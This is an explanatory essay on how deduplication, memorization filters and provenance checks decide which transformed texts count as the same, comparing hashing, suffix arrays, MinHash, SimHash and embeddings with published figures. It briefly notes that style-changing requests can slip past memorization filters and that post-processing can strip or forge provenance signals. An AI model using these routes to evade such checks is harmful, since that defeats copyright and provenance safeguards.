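# Which transformations should count as the same content in AI output and data filters

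## What it means for a filter to treat two works as the same

Content matching uses a computer to decide whether one piece of text, code, music or imagery is a copy of another. A program can easily find exact copies by comparing files byte by byte, but copies rarely stay exact. A news site may reformat an article, a musician may upload a song in a new key, or a phone may recompress a photograph. Each of these changes is a transformation, and a matching program (a detector) needs a rule for which transformed versions still count as the same work.

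AI developers and online platforms depend on such rules for three tasks. Developers delete repeated works from the data before training a model, which is called deduplication. Some also add a memorization filter to the finished model to block outputs that match the training data. Platforms run provenance checks, which use an attached record, a fingerprint or a watermark to trace where content came from. In each task, the detector can make a false match, where it treats two works as the same when they should count as different, or a missed match, where it does not detect a changed copy.

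### What the errors cost

Deduplication has the mildest errors. Removing near-duplicates cuts redundancy, memorization and training cost and helps a model generalize, according to *FOLD* (2026), a paper on deduplicating growing datasets, so each missed match slightly reduces those gains. Missed matches can also make a test unreliable. In *On the De-duplication of the Lakh MIDI Dataset*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found 38,134 duplicates, even on the strictest setting, among 178,561 files of digital sheet music that many researchers use to train music generators. Splitting that collection at random would therefore test a model partly on songs it saw in training.

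A false match here deletes an original document. To a developer with trillions of words, one lost page hardly matters, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says so fairly openly: its pipeline puts speed and catching duplicates first and accepts some false matches. A library sees it differently. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, processed 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library and chose to mark repeated paragraphs and leave them in place, so that a user who disagrees with the detector still has the text. (They made an exception for two groups of notices about overdue-book fines.)

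Most repetition on the web comes from reposting and boilerplate, with nobody trying to hide it. One exception is Poison Fountain, a feed of documents with planted errors that writes new text on every request. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines 2,000 documents collected from the feed. Every error that the researchers confirmed by hand appeared exactly once, while the text that recurred was clean material such as licence boilerplate. A filter for repeated text would presumably catch the clean material and miss the errors.

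When a memorization filter misses a match, the result can be a lawsuit. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the training, but a growing number challenge the outputs, and a near-verbatim copy, with small edits, can also infringe. Near-verbatim output can also leak private information. A false match blocks an ordinary sentence. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocks any run of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) found in the training data. If *n* is too small, the filter blocks common phrases, and if it is too large, the filter misses copied passages.

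A filter that blocks only exact copies can fail even when no one is trying to evade it. When Ippolito and colleagues blocked exact copying, their models instead produced close variants with altered spelling, punctuation or spacing. Users can also evade the filter deliberately by asking for a passage in a changed style.

C2PA, a technical standard for content provenance, attaches a signed record of origin to a file, but a screenshot or re-encoding removes the record. A platform can try to recover it by computing a fingerprint of the content and looking that up in a registry. A missed match leaves the content without its history, while a false match attaches somebody else's. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that a registry of millions of items therefore needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons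 or lower. If a registry holds *N* items and each comparison has probability *p* of a false match, a query for content not in the registry produces *Np* false matches on average. At one in ten million, their test registry of 98,985 images gives about one false match per hundred queries, and a registry of ten million would give one per query.

Some attackers want to republish a registered picture without its label, while others want an unrelated picture to match a registered one and so gain its credentials. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), simple post-processing can be enough to remove or forge provenance signals, and defences lag behind the attacks.

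### From a change to a match

A detector is invariant to a transformation if it gives the same result before and after it. For example, someone might retype "The committee met on 3 May, and adjourned." without capitals or punctuation and with a stray double space. The easy way to make a detector invariant to these changes is to have a program reduce every variant to a standard version, called a canonical form, before comparing. If the rule is "lower-case letters, no punctuation, single spaces", both versions become "the committee met on 3 may and adjourned". The program then computes a fingerprint, a short code that it can look up in an index, and compares codes instead of texts.

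Pipelines differ in which changes to a text they ignore. The one in *CORTEX* (2026) standardizes spacing and character encoding but leaves case and punctuation alone, so it would keep both versions of the sentence. *CCNet* (2019), an older pipeline for web text, lower-cases everything, strips punctuation and accents, and replaces numbers with 0. This helps it match menus and cookie notices that differ only in a number, but it also gives the minutes of 3 May and the minutes of 9 May the same fingerprint if they are otherwise identical. When two different works have the same or nearly the same fingerprint, it is called a collision, and this one results directly from the chosen rule. *A Survey on Information Retrieval, Text Categorization, and Web Crawling* (2012) gives a standard example of the same problem with full stops, where dropping them matches U.S.A. with USA but also matches a company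 named C.A.T. with cat.

Some transformations are harmless on any view. For example, a computer can store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and a reader sees no difference. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found that scanned books are inconsistent in details like this. They use a heavily simplified canonical form only for comparison and never publish it, which seems a sensible way to let the detector ignore such differences without changing the text readers get.

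Ordinary fingerprints change completely when one letter changes, so substituting a single word still defeats the method. Catching near-duplicates, works that differ only slightly under a stated measure, takes a similarity score. One approach uses fingerprints that change only slightly when the text does. For example, Lowry-Duda and colleagues give each paragraph a 128-bit code and match two paragraphs if their codes differ in at most 5 bits. Another approach uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that works it treats as similar lie close together. Either way, somebody must set a threshold, the score above which two works count as a match.

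Choi and colleagues had a team member with a degree in composition listen to the matches for 100 randomly chosen files. At the threshold they had tuned on a labelled subset, 20.2% of the matches were irrelevant and another 6.9% were merely similar. Raising the threshold to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, cut each of those shares to 2.22% and reduced the number of files to remove from 68,075 to 38,134. This 44% fall is more than false matches alone would explain if the listening sample is representative, so the stricter threshold probably misses many real duplicates.

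A threshold also works badly when the canonical form keeps details that should be ignored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts insertions, deletions and substitutions between a model's output and the original passage, and allows up to five. Some outputs that the researchers considered clearly memorized exceeded this limit because of differences in punctuation and formatting.

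### Three ways to gain an invariance

Reducing works to a canonical form is one of three general methods for deciding whether two works are the same, and transposition alone is enough to compare the methods. Transposing a piece shifts every note up or down by the same amount, and most listeners would say the tune stays the same.

A program can handle transposition by converting every piece to a canonical form, moving it to a common key before comparing. This takes one computation per work and covers every possible shift. The method is weak where the rule that picks the key is inconsistent. For example, if the rule lines pieces up by their most frequent pitch, an edit that changes which pitch is most frequent will leave the edited copy in a different key from the original, and the two may not match.

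Alternatively, the program can leave the stored works alone and search for the query in all twelve keys. Kazempourradi and colleagues do the equivalent for images, testing a perceptual hash (a fingerprint of how a picture looks) with the query's eight flipped and rotated variants. The method is exact for the listed variants, but combining transformations multiplies the searches. Twelve keys at ten speeds require 120 searches, and each extra search adds another chance of a false match. Rotation by any angle has no finite list of variants. A related technique averages a network's output over the variants. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that this beats training on altered copies, which in turn beats doing nothing, though *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that exact averaging is often intractable for continuous families of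 transformations.

Training on altered copies builds the invariance into the network. Choi and colleagues took pieces of music, shifted them by up to six semitones, shuffled the instruments and dropped some of the notes, and trained a network to give each piece and its altered copy nearby embeddings. With the threshold set so that nine in ten declared matches were correct, the network found 33.9% of the duplicates, against 25.3% for the same network without this part of the training. This kind of training can handle changes that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, and it combines many of them without adding computation to each search. However, it gives no guarantees, and the network still missed two thirds of the duplicates, many of them probably new arrangements that the simple alterations did not resemble. The designer also has to choose the transformations in advance, as *Test-Time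 Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) points out, and adding one later means compute-intensive retraining. A registry would also have to recompute every stored embedding.

### Why "similar enough" is not sameness

Suppose a detector counts two passages as a match when they differ in at most 15% of their words. Passage A has 100 words. Passage B replaces ten of them, and passage C keeps B's replacements and replaces ten more. A matches B and B matches C, since each pair differs in 10% of its words. But A and C differ in 20%, so they do not match.

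Sameness is transitive, meaning that if A is the same work as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. Comparing canonical forms preserves this property, because two texts that both reduce to the same string as B must reduce to the same string as each other. A threshold on differences does not preserve it at any value, since someone can always build a chain of steps that each fall within the threshold but together exceed it.

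This matters when a pipeline sorts works into groups and keeps one from each. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which links every pair of documents whose estimated similarity is at least 0.8, treats all documents connected through a series of links as one cluster, and keeps one document from each cluster. A, B and C then form one group. If the pipeline keeps A, it deletes C, although it would have kept both if B had not been on the web. In a longer chain, where each step replaces ten more of the original words, the eleventh passage shares no word with the first but is still in the same group.

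The best measurements of the damage come from entity resolution, the task of finding database records that describe the same real-world thing. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two branches of a restaurant called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A third record contains only the name. It matches both branches because nothing in it conflicts with either, and chaining then merges the two branches.

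Pavani and colleagues compared grouping with and without chaining on six datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of declared pairs that are right with the share of true pairs the system finds. Chaining raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 on a set of bibliographic records, by joining scattered versions of the same entry, but lowered it from 0.540 to 0.000 on 193,750 music records. They suggest that chaining is safe when more than 90% of the declared pairs are right beforehand. Their results don't quite support this, because chaining lowered the score from 0.889 to 0.771 on a set of place names where 99.4% of the declared pairs had been right.

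To fix this, they compare up to three representatives from each of two groups before merging them, and refuse the merge if any comparison fails. This raised the place-name score to 0.972 but the music-record score only to 0.277. The pipeline in the *Olmo 3* language model report (2025) also rechecks pairs inside its groups to remove false matches. This helps, but it can't settle the case of A, B and C, where both links are correct by the stated measure. *TransClean* (2025) uses such triples as a warning sign of false matches. They work as a statistical signal but can't prove that any particular link is wrong. Checking also takes computation, and Reflection AI's pipeline skips the full comparison for some highly repetitive groups, where long chains seem most likely.

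Lowry-Duda and colleagues also chain their matches, and rely on a strict threshold to keep the chains short. But this threshold left variations of one library notice in separate groups, which were the two largest they found, with 21,056 and 19,072 copies.

The threshold does not determine which works should count as the same. Pavani and colleagues call that choice a "business decision". Choi and colleagues say it depends on the task. Two arrangements of one song are duplicates for someone training a music generator, but may be separate examples for someone training a system to write arrangements. It may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that as models become more capable, training on a document and training on its translation change their parameters in increasingly similar directions, so translations act more like exact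 repeats. Someone therefore has to choose, for each use, which transformations the detector will ignore. That choice will lead the detector to wrongly flag some original work, including independent creation, where someone arrives at something similar without copying.

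## Matching the wording of texts

Most text pipelines compare wording rather than meaning, and treat two documents as the same if they share enough of the same words in the same order. Four methods account for nearly all of these comparisons, and they differ in which edits they ignore. A 100-word passage is enough to show the differences if someone changes one word in the middle, then ten words spread evenly through it, then every fifth word.

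### Exact hashing

In exact hashing, a pipeline computes a fingerprint of each whole document with a standard function such as SHA-256 and keeps one document per fingerprint. The method ignores only the edits that the canonical form removes, so it misses all three edited passages.

Exact matching still removes most of the repetition on the web, because crawlers keep fetching the same pages. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) combined 26 crawls of German university websites. Hashing the text of each page without normalizing it was enough to cut 786 million texts to 111 million. For PDFs, they hashed the files first, extracted text from the 15.0 million distinct ones, then hashed the text and removed another 2.4 million. Those files had different bytes but gave identical text, so extraction itself reduced them to a canonical form.

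Exact hashing misses duplicates that have small differences, which are common. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares methods on 13,197 prompts that people had typed to a chatbot. Exact hashing marked 5.81% as duplicates, while MinHash, which tolerates small edits, marked 31.32%. Some of the additional matches may be false, since many prompts are short and open with stock phrases.

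### Suffix arrays

Exact hashing also misses a copied paragraph inside an otherwise new page, because the rest of the page changes the fingerprint. To find it, a program has to search for long runs of text that occur more than once in the collection. Comparing every run with every other would take far too long, so pipelines sort the text first.

Suppose the whole collection is the word "banana". Its suffixes, the pieces that run from some letter to the end, are banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Any string that occurs twice begins two suffixes, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning together. Here "ana" begins both ana and anana, which are next to each other in the list. The program therefore goes through the list once, comparing each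 suffix with the next, and records every pair whose shared beginning is long enough.

This method ignores changes outside the shared run, such as a new headline, different surrounding text or a new order of long passages. Any edit inside the run breaks it, so the minimum length matters a great deal. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), chose 50 tokens after checking 25-token matches by hand, finding no false ones, and doubling the length for safety. At 50 tokens, the passage with one changed word still matches, because about 50 words on each side of the change are the same. With ten changes, the longest unchanged run is roughly nine words, so the method finds no match.

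The pipeline in *Olmo 3* requires a repeated run of 500 bytes, or some 80 English words, so it would miss our passage after even the single change in the middle. It partly makes up for this in longer texts by deleting a whole stretch, including the altered words, if the stretch begins and ends with repeated 500-byte runs and such runs cover at least 80% of it. This suits long boilerplate in which only a name or a date varies.

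### MinHash and banding

MinHash handles scattered edits by treating a document as a set of shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words. Our passage has 96 five-word shingles: words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on up to words 96 to 100. The similarity of two documents A and B is their Jaccard overlap, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

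J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Changing one word in the middle of the 100-word text alters the five shingles that contain it. The two versions then share 91 shingles out of 91 + 5 + 5 = 101, an overlap of about 0.90. Ten well-spaced changes alter 50 shingles and leave 46 in common out of 146, an overlap of about 0.32. Changing every fifth word alters every shingle and reduces the overlap to 0, although 80 words are unchanged and a reader would still recognise the copy.

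Computing this for every pair of documents in a large collection is impossible, so MinHash estimates it from short signatures. Take a hash function that assigns each shingle a random number, and keep only the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly their Jaccard overlap, for the following reason. Consider all the shingles in A and B together. One of them has the smallest number overall, and since the numbers are random, each shingle is equally likely to be the one. If that shingle is in both documents, it supplies the minimum for both, and the two values agree. If it is only in A, then B's minimum comes from some other shingle with a larger number, and the values differ. The same holds with A and B swapped. So the values agree exactly when the winning shingle lies in the shared part, which has probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.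 (This assumes that no two shingles receive the same number, which is nearly true of long hashes.)

One agreement is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with *k* different hash functions and uses the share that agree as its estimate. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a web collection in Somali, gives the standard error as the square root of J(1 − J)/k. With 64 functions and a true overlap J of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06.

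The program still needs to avoid comparing every signature with every other. Locality-sensitive hashing does this by cutting each signature into *b* bands of *r* values and looking up each band in an index. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every value in at least one band. If their overlap is *s*, the *r* values in one band all agree with probability s^r, so a band fails with probability 1 − s^r. All *b* bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of becoming a candidate pair is therefore:

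1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 values, the passage with one changed word almost always becomes a candidate (the chance of missing it is around one in 70 million). The passage with ten changes becomes a candidate about 6% of the time, and the one with every fifth word changed does so only through accidental hash collisions.

Pipelines choose quite different bands. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8 and aims at an overlap of 0.8, as does *Mix, MinHash, and Match* with 14 bands of 8. The formula gives these chances of proposing a pair:

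| Configuration | Overlap 0.32 | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.8 | Overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1*, 16 bands of 4 | 15% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Worked example, 20 bands of 5 | 6% | 47% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, 14 bands of 8 | 0.1% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX*, 8 bands of 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 77% | 99% |
| *Olmo 3*, 26 bands of 11 | under 0.1% | 1% | 90% | over 99.9% |

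A loose setting produces many candidate pairs whose overlap is below the target, so a careful pipeline checks them. *SomaliWeb v1* computes each candidate's exact overlap and keeps the pair only if it reaches 0.80. Idahl and colleagues used MinHash to estimate how much of their collection already appears in other German datasets, and they describe the results as candidates, not verified duplicates. A strict setting misses real copies near the target, and later checks can't recover them.

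The rows of the table also use different shingles, so the same edit gives a different overlap in each. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses runs of five characters instead of five words. With these, changing every fifth word of our passage would give an overlap of roughly a half instead of 0. But unrelated texts in the same language share many more five-character runs than five-word runs.

Some large edits barely change a MinHash score. Moving a paragraph alters only the few shingles that cross its edges, and pasting the same paragraph in twice adds almost nothing, since a set doesn't count repeats. But MinHash handles excerpts badly. If someone quotes our whole passage inside a 1,000-word article, the overlap is 96/996, or just under 0.10. After deduplicating its collection, *Wieszcz-XIX* tested separately for containment and found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were at least half contained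 in the rest of the collection.

### SimHash

SimHash also tolerates scattered edits, but it compares whole fingerprints and has no bands. It breaks a document into features, such as runs of nine characters, and hashes each one to, say, 128 bits. For each bit position, it adds one for every feature whose hash has a 1 there and subtracts one for every feature whose hash has a 0. The fingerprint's bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. A small edit changes only a few features, so it flips only bits whose totals were near zero. *Deduplication*, a set of USC lecture notes, points out that an ordinary hash such as MD5 lacks this property.

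The expected share of differing bits is the angle between the two documents' feature counts divided by 180 degrees. Changing one five-letter word should therefore change eight or nine of 128 bits for a 600-character passage, and about five for a 2,000-character page. Lowry-Duda and colleagues allow a difference of up to five bits between paragraphs and six between pages. With these limits, two copies of a short paragraph usually no longer match after one word is changed, while two copies of a page usually still do. The limits are sensible for a library that mainly wants to catch repeat scans, but the detector tolerates much less change than the term "near-duplicate" suggests.

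Repetitive text is a particular weakness. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found that rows of dots, common in tables of contents, could dominate the vote and make unrelated pages look alike. They now hash only runs with at least four distinct characters and exempt pages under 50 characters.

### What deduplication achieves, and how much it misses

In 2021, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding ideas repeated 61,036 times in C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web text that many developers had used. C4's creators had already deduplicated it by hashing paragraphs. Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original data and on two further deduplicated versions, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a 50-token run copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the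 data, the share of memorized tokens was 1.926% for the original, 0.189% after MinHash deduplication and 0.138% after suffix-array deduplication.

The well-known tenfold fall in copying is for the MinHash version after one pass through the training data. After a second pass, its advantage shrank to about sixfold (0.264% against 1.571%), and the suffix-array version's shrank from about fourteenfold to about ninefold. These models are tiny by current standards, and the count leaves out near-verbatim copies. Still, both methods greatly reduced copying without making the models worse at predicting new text.

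Later studies mostly compare how many copies each method finds. *Evaluation of Document Deduplication Algorithms for Large Text Corpora* (Leveling, Helmer and colleagues, 2025), a study from Germany's Lamarr Institute, tested MinHash, exact hashes, SimHash, suffix arrays and a scalable Bloom filter on film subtitles and web text in five languages. Precision, the share of declared matches that were right, ranged from 0.833 to 0.985. Recall, the share of true duplicates found, ranged from 0.247 to 0.989. Because recall varied much more than precision, the choice of method mainly affects how many copies stay in the data. The researchers judged MinHash the best overall.

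MinHash's main drawback is the size of its index. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) replaces the index with one Bloom filter per band. A Bloom filter is a row of bits. Adding an item sets a few of them to 1, and a later item counts as already seen if all of its bits are 1. The filter never misses an item that was added, but it sometimes counts a new item as already seen. On 39 million academic papers, this method cut the running time from over 37 hours to three and the index from over 200 gigabytes to 11.

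Accuracy on a labelled test stayed within 1% of ordinary MinHash's. Khan and colleagues built the test from 50,000 scientific documents, in which the copies were either the same paper run through a different text extractor or a randomly shortened version. MinHash did best with single-word shingles and a threshold of 0.5, far looser than the usual 0.8, and recall was still only 0.7 to 0.9. The shortened copies probably explain much of this, since a paper cut in half keeps only about half of the original's five-word shingles. These settings are a poor fit for a developer whose duplicates are mostly reposted web pages.

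Bloom filters also have to be sized in advance for the expected collection. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) showed in *PUFFER* that LSHBloom's false matches increase once a collection exceeds its planned size. Their own system stores the exact band keys in sorted files on disk, and the AI company Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents.

Open pipelines now usually combine methods. *Olmo 3* started from 38.7 billion web documents that had passed its quality filters. Exact hashing cut them to 12.7 billion, MinHash to 9.8 billion, and suffix arrays to 9.7 billion. MinHash always matches identical texts too, but exact hashing takes much less computation, so running it first saves time. For the MinHash stage, the developers split the collection into 32 parts and deduplicated each separately, so copies in different parts were never compared. If the split was random, a document and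 its only near-copy had about a 3% chance of landing in the same part, while pages with hundreds of copies would still have shrunk to a few dozen at most. The stage would then mostly remove heavily repeated text, which is also the text that models memorize most, and leave most pairs in place.

All of these methods work poorly when noise is heavy. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, by Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, trained students labeled every copied article on the front pages of 973 historical American newspapers for a few chosen days. Local editors had shortened many of the articles, and scanning had garbled others. True copies had an average five-word overlap of only 23%, and 19% of the pairs shared no run of ten words. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the students' groups and 0 means chance, MinHash scored 73.7, against 91.5 for a network that compares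 embeddings. Scanned books and badly extracted PDFs have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### False matches on templates, notices and short documents

Wording methods count shared words without regard to which words matter, so they go wrong on pages built from a template. In C4, Lee and colleagues' detector matched an advertisement for parking near a restaurant called Pop Tacos with one for parking near a restaurant called Il Sole. It also matched a page comparing prices for a procedure at a Brooklyn hospital with a page comparing prices for a different procedure at a New Jersey hospital. Only the names distinguish the pages in each pair, and they are a small share of the words. Deleting one page from each pair does very little harm to someone training a language model, but someone collecting facts about hospitals would lose a record.

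Legal notices cause the same error in human-written text. Suppose two unrelated 40-word news items each carry the same 400-word licence notice. Each document has 436 five-word shingles, and 396 of them lie entirely inside the notice. The overlap is 396/476, or 0.83, so the two items pass a threshold of 0.8 and the pipeline deletes one. The overlap is even higher when the news items are shorter. Checking the exact overlap doesn't help, because it really is 0.83. Removing the notice before comparing does help, and a suffix array can do this. But Lee and colleagues warn that attribution also recurs across documents, so removing repeated passages could strip out the credit and leave the content.

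Short documents cause missed matches too. A ten-word sentence has six five-word shingles, and changing its fifth word alters five of them, reducing the overlap to 1/11. Suffix-array methods cannot match documents shorter than their minimum run. In one collection of single news sentences, 90% of the entries were under 50 tokens, so Lee and colleagues' suffix-array method removed only an eighth as much text as MinHash. Many pipelines avoid the problem by dropping short texts. Idahl and colleagues, for example, keep only texts longer than 300 characters.

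### How chains of matches delete too much

Chaining matches together makes these errors worse, because one wrong match merges two whole groups. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 280 groups of more than 5,000 documents, one of them with 250,933. A pipeline that keeps one document per group would keep only 280 documents from all of these groups.

In a test by Silcock and colleagues on 10 million newspaper articles, MinHash put the average reprinted article in a group of 11.55 articles, while their embedding method gave 6.41, close to the average in the hand-labelled data. They set MinHash to 15 bands of 2 so that it would tolerate noise. With those bands, two articles with an overlap of only 0.1 match 14% of the time, and a collection of millions contains very many such pairs. They also used community detection, which splits groups that only a few links hold together. Without it, MinHash's score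 on the labelled data fell from 73.7 to 67.7.

*Olmo 3* rechecks the documents inside each group, and in effect requires more overlap in large groups, which are the most likely to have formed because of boilerplate. In groups of fewer than 500 documents, the pipeline compares every pair exactly. In larger groups, it runs MinHash again with 200 bands of 31. By the banding formula, this catches 99.9% of pairs with an overlap of 0.9 but only 18% of pairs with an overlap of 0.8.

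PUFFER doesn't build chains, because Yang and colleagues expected common boilerplate to produce enormous groups. Among the documents that share a band key, it keeps the earliest and drops the rest. This reduces the chaining problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier case of A, B and C, only A and C fail to match. If the documents arrive in the order A, B, C, PUFFER drops B as a copy of A, then C as a copy of B, even though B is already gone. If B arrives last, A and C both survive. If a long chain arrived in random order, about a third of its documents would survive, whereas grouping the whole chain would leave only one. The index also keeps the keys of documents that it dropped as copies of older ones, so PUFFER can delete a document in a later batch for resembling one the collection no longer contains. Yang and colleagues chose to keep these keys so that a developer can later withdraw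 a dataset without rebuilding the index.

A developer can also keep a record of what the deletion removed. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web text, keeps one document from each group and gives it a weight that increases with the group's size, so that developers can repeat widely copied documents during training. The weight is capped for very large groups, which are usually spam or boilerplate. Weighting restores the frequency of a text that really was repeated, but it can't restore a different text that a chain put in the same group. The pipeline's other setting avoids this loss by keeping every document and only labeling its group.

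## Matching the meaning of texts

If someone rewrites "The committee met on 3 May and adjourned" as "Members held their meeting on 3 May, then broke up", the two sentences share no run of more than three words. MinHash over five-word shingles therefore gives the pair a score of 0, as it does for a sentence and its French translation. To catch such pairs, pipelines compare embeddings instead of words.

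### Deduplication by embeddings

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, set out the usual recipe. For text, they ran each document through a small language model and used the last layer's output for the final token as the document's embedding. They then sorted these embeddings into 11,000 clusters of nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Within each cluster, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

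cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program counted pairs that scored at least 1 − ε, for a small number ε, as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it kept the document least similar to the centre of the cluster and deleted the rest.

Comparing only within clusters cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 11,000 when there are 11,000 clusters of equal size. It misses any pair that k-means splits between two clusters, but this seems to matter little. When Abbas and colleagues used the method on images, varying the number of clusters from 10,000 to 70,000 barely changed the accuracy of the model they then trained. NVIDIA documents the same steps for its data-processing tools.

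A model with 125 million parameters trained on C4, the web collection from the previous section, did about as well when this method removed 20% of the data as when MinHash removed 4%. Training longer on a heavily pruned collection gave results as good as training on the full collection, with 10–15% less computation. These savings are useful, but the models were very small.

The method's weak point is its threshold, ε. Abbas and colleagues tuned it by hand until the collection reached the size they wanted, so it reflects that target more than a judgment about when two texts mean the same thing. At strict settings, the method mostly deleted templated text in which a name or a place varied. At looser settings, it deleted different advertisements for Nike shoes. Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates, which carry largely the same information, from redundant data, such as photographs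 of two golden retrievers in two parks, but the score does not show which is which.

### What rewording does to the score

An exact copy scores 1. A good paraphrase or translation usually scores high but below 1, and how far below depends on the embedding model. Kazdan and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating each model on pairs known to share a meaning, such as translations. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four embedding models and found that the same score corresponded to very different degrees of similarity. For one model, more than 40% of high-scoring pairs were false matches. A threshold from another pipeline is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is used with the same embedding model.

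Changing a fact can lower the similarity score less than changing the wording does. To build a web collection, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan first ran MinHash, which cut 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion. An embedding step then removed another 19.4%. Much of what it found was the same page crawled on different dates or templated pages, such as tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for different states. Li and colleagues call the templated pages semantically equivalent. That seems wrong to me when two pages give different tax rates, even if a language model gains little from reading both.

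They also had GPT-4o label pairs in each score range to find out how often a high score was a false match. The last column of the table gives the rate after a change to the method that I explain below.

| Cosine similarity | Points per match | False matches, single match | False matches, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
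| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Even above 0.99, more than a third of the matches were false.

MinHash had already removed the plain copies, so the highest-scoring matches were probably full of templates. A common cut-off of 0.95 includes score ranges where 35% to 55% of matches are false.

To reduce these errors, Li and colleagues replaced the cut-off with voting. Each match gives a document the points in the table, and the program deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10. False matches fell in every range. Because a single match is never enough for deletion, a page with exactly one reworded copy always survives, and so does the copy. However, a tax page built from the same template as dozens of others easily collects enough points to be deleted. Voting therefore protects isolated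 documents much better than it protects templated pages with different facts. Even so, models with 3 billion parameters did worse when Li and colleagues left out the embedding step, so deleting all this text helped training overall.

### How a model's ability changes what counts as a repeat

Whether a translation is redundant also depends on the model that trains on it. Kazdan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 educational web texts, each cut to at most 2,000 tokens. They made six altered versions of every text:

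- one with 5% of its characters swapped at random
- one with 5% of its words deleted
- one with every other letter capitalised
- machine translations into Chinese, French and German

For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. They then compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and the altered version with the similarity for two unrelated English texts.

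In the weaker models, several kinds of altered text were no closer to their originals than unrelated English texts, because language and capitalisation dominated the gradient. In stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer. Early in training, comparing gradients distinguished altered versions from unrelated texts no better than chance, and larger models learned to separate them in fewer steps.

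None of the six changes was a paraphrase. Swapping characters or dropping words leaves most of the wording in place, and only translation replaces all of it. A model that matches a text with its Chinese translation would probably also match it with an English paraphrase, but the experiment didn't test this.

Kazdan and colleagues define two documents as effective duplicates, for a given model and tolerance ε, if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε. The same pair can therefore be duplicates for one model but not for another. To estimate the effect of such duplicates, they split each gradient into an average part common to all documents, a part that depends on meaning, and a part that depends on wording. Once the common part is removed, ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from meaning. At ρ = 0, a translation is as new to the model as an unrelated text,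 and at ρ = 1 it acts like an exact repeat.

Suppose a developer trains on *n* documents drawn from *K* equally common meanings. If the documents were independent, averaging their gradients would divide the variance by *n*. But any two documents share a meaning with probability 1/*K*, and their gradients then have correlation ρ. Adding up all the pairs multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1)/K, so the collection is worth only this many independent documents:

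n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

If a billion documents (n = 10⁹) share a hundred million meanings (K = 10⁸), each meaning appears about ten times. With ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 2 and the collection is equivalent to 5 × 10⁸ independent documents. With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 6 and the equivalent is about 1.7 × 10⁸, so the stronger model gets a third as much independent signal from the same files. Adding more documents with the same meanings can never raise the equivalent number above K/ρ, which is 2 × 10⁸ in the second case.

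These values of ρ are illustrations, and real meanings are not equally common. For uneven frequencies, Kazdan and colleagues replace *K* with one divided by the chance that two random documents share a meaning. The formula also treats the part of the gradient that depends on wording as noise, but when the goal is to teach a model French, the French wording is a large part of a translation's value.

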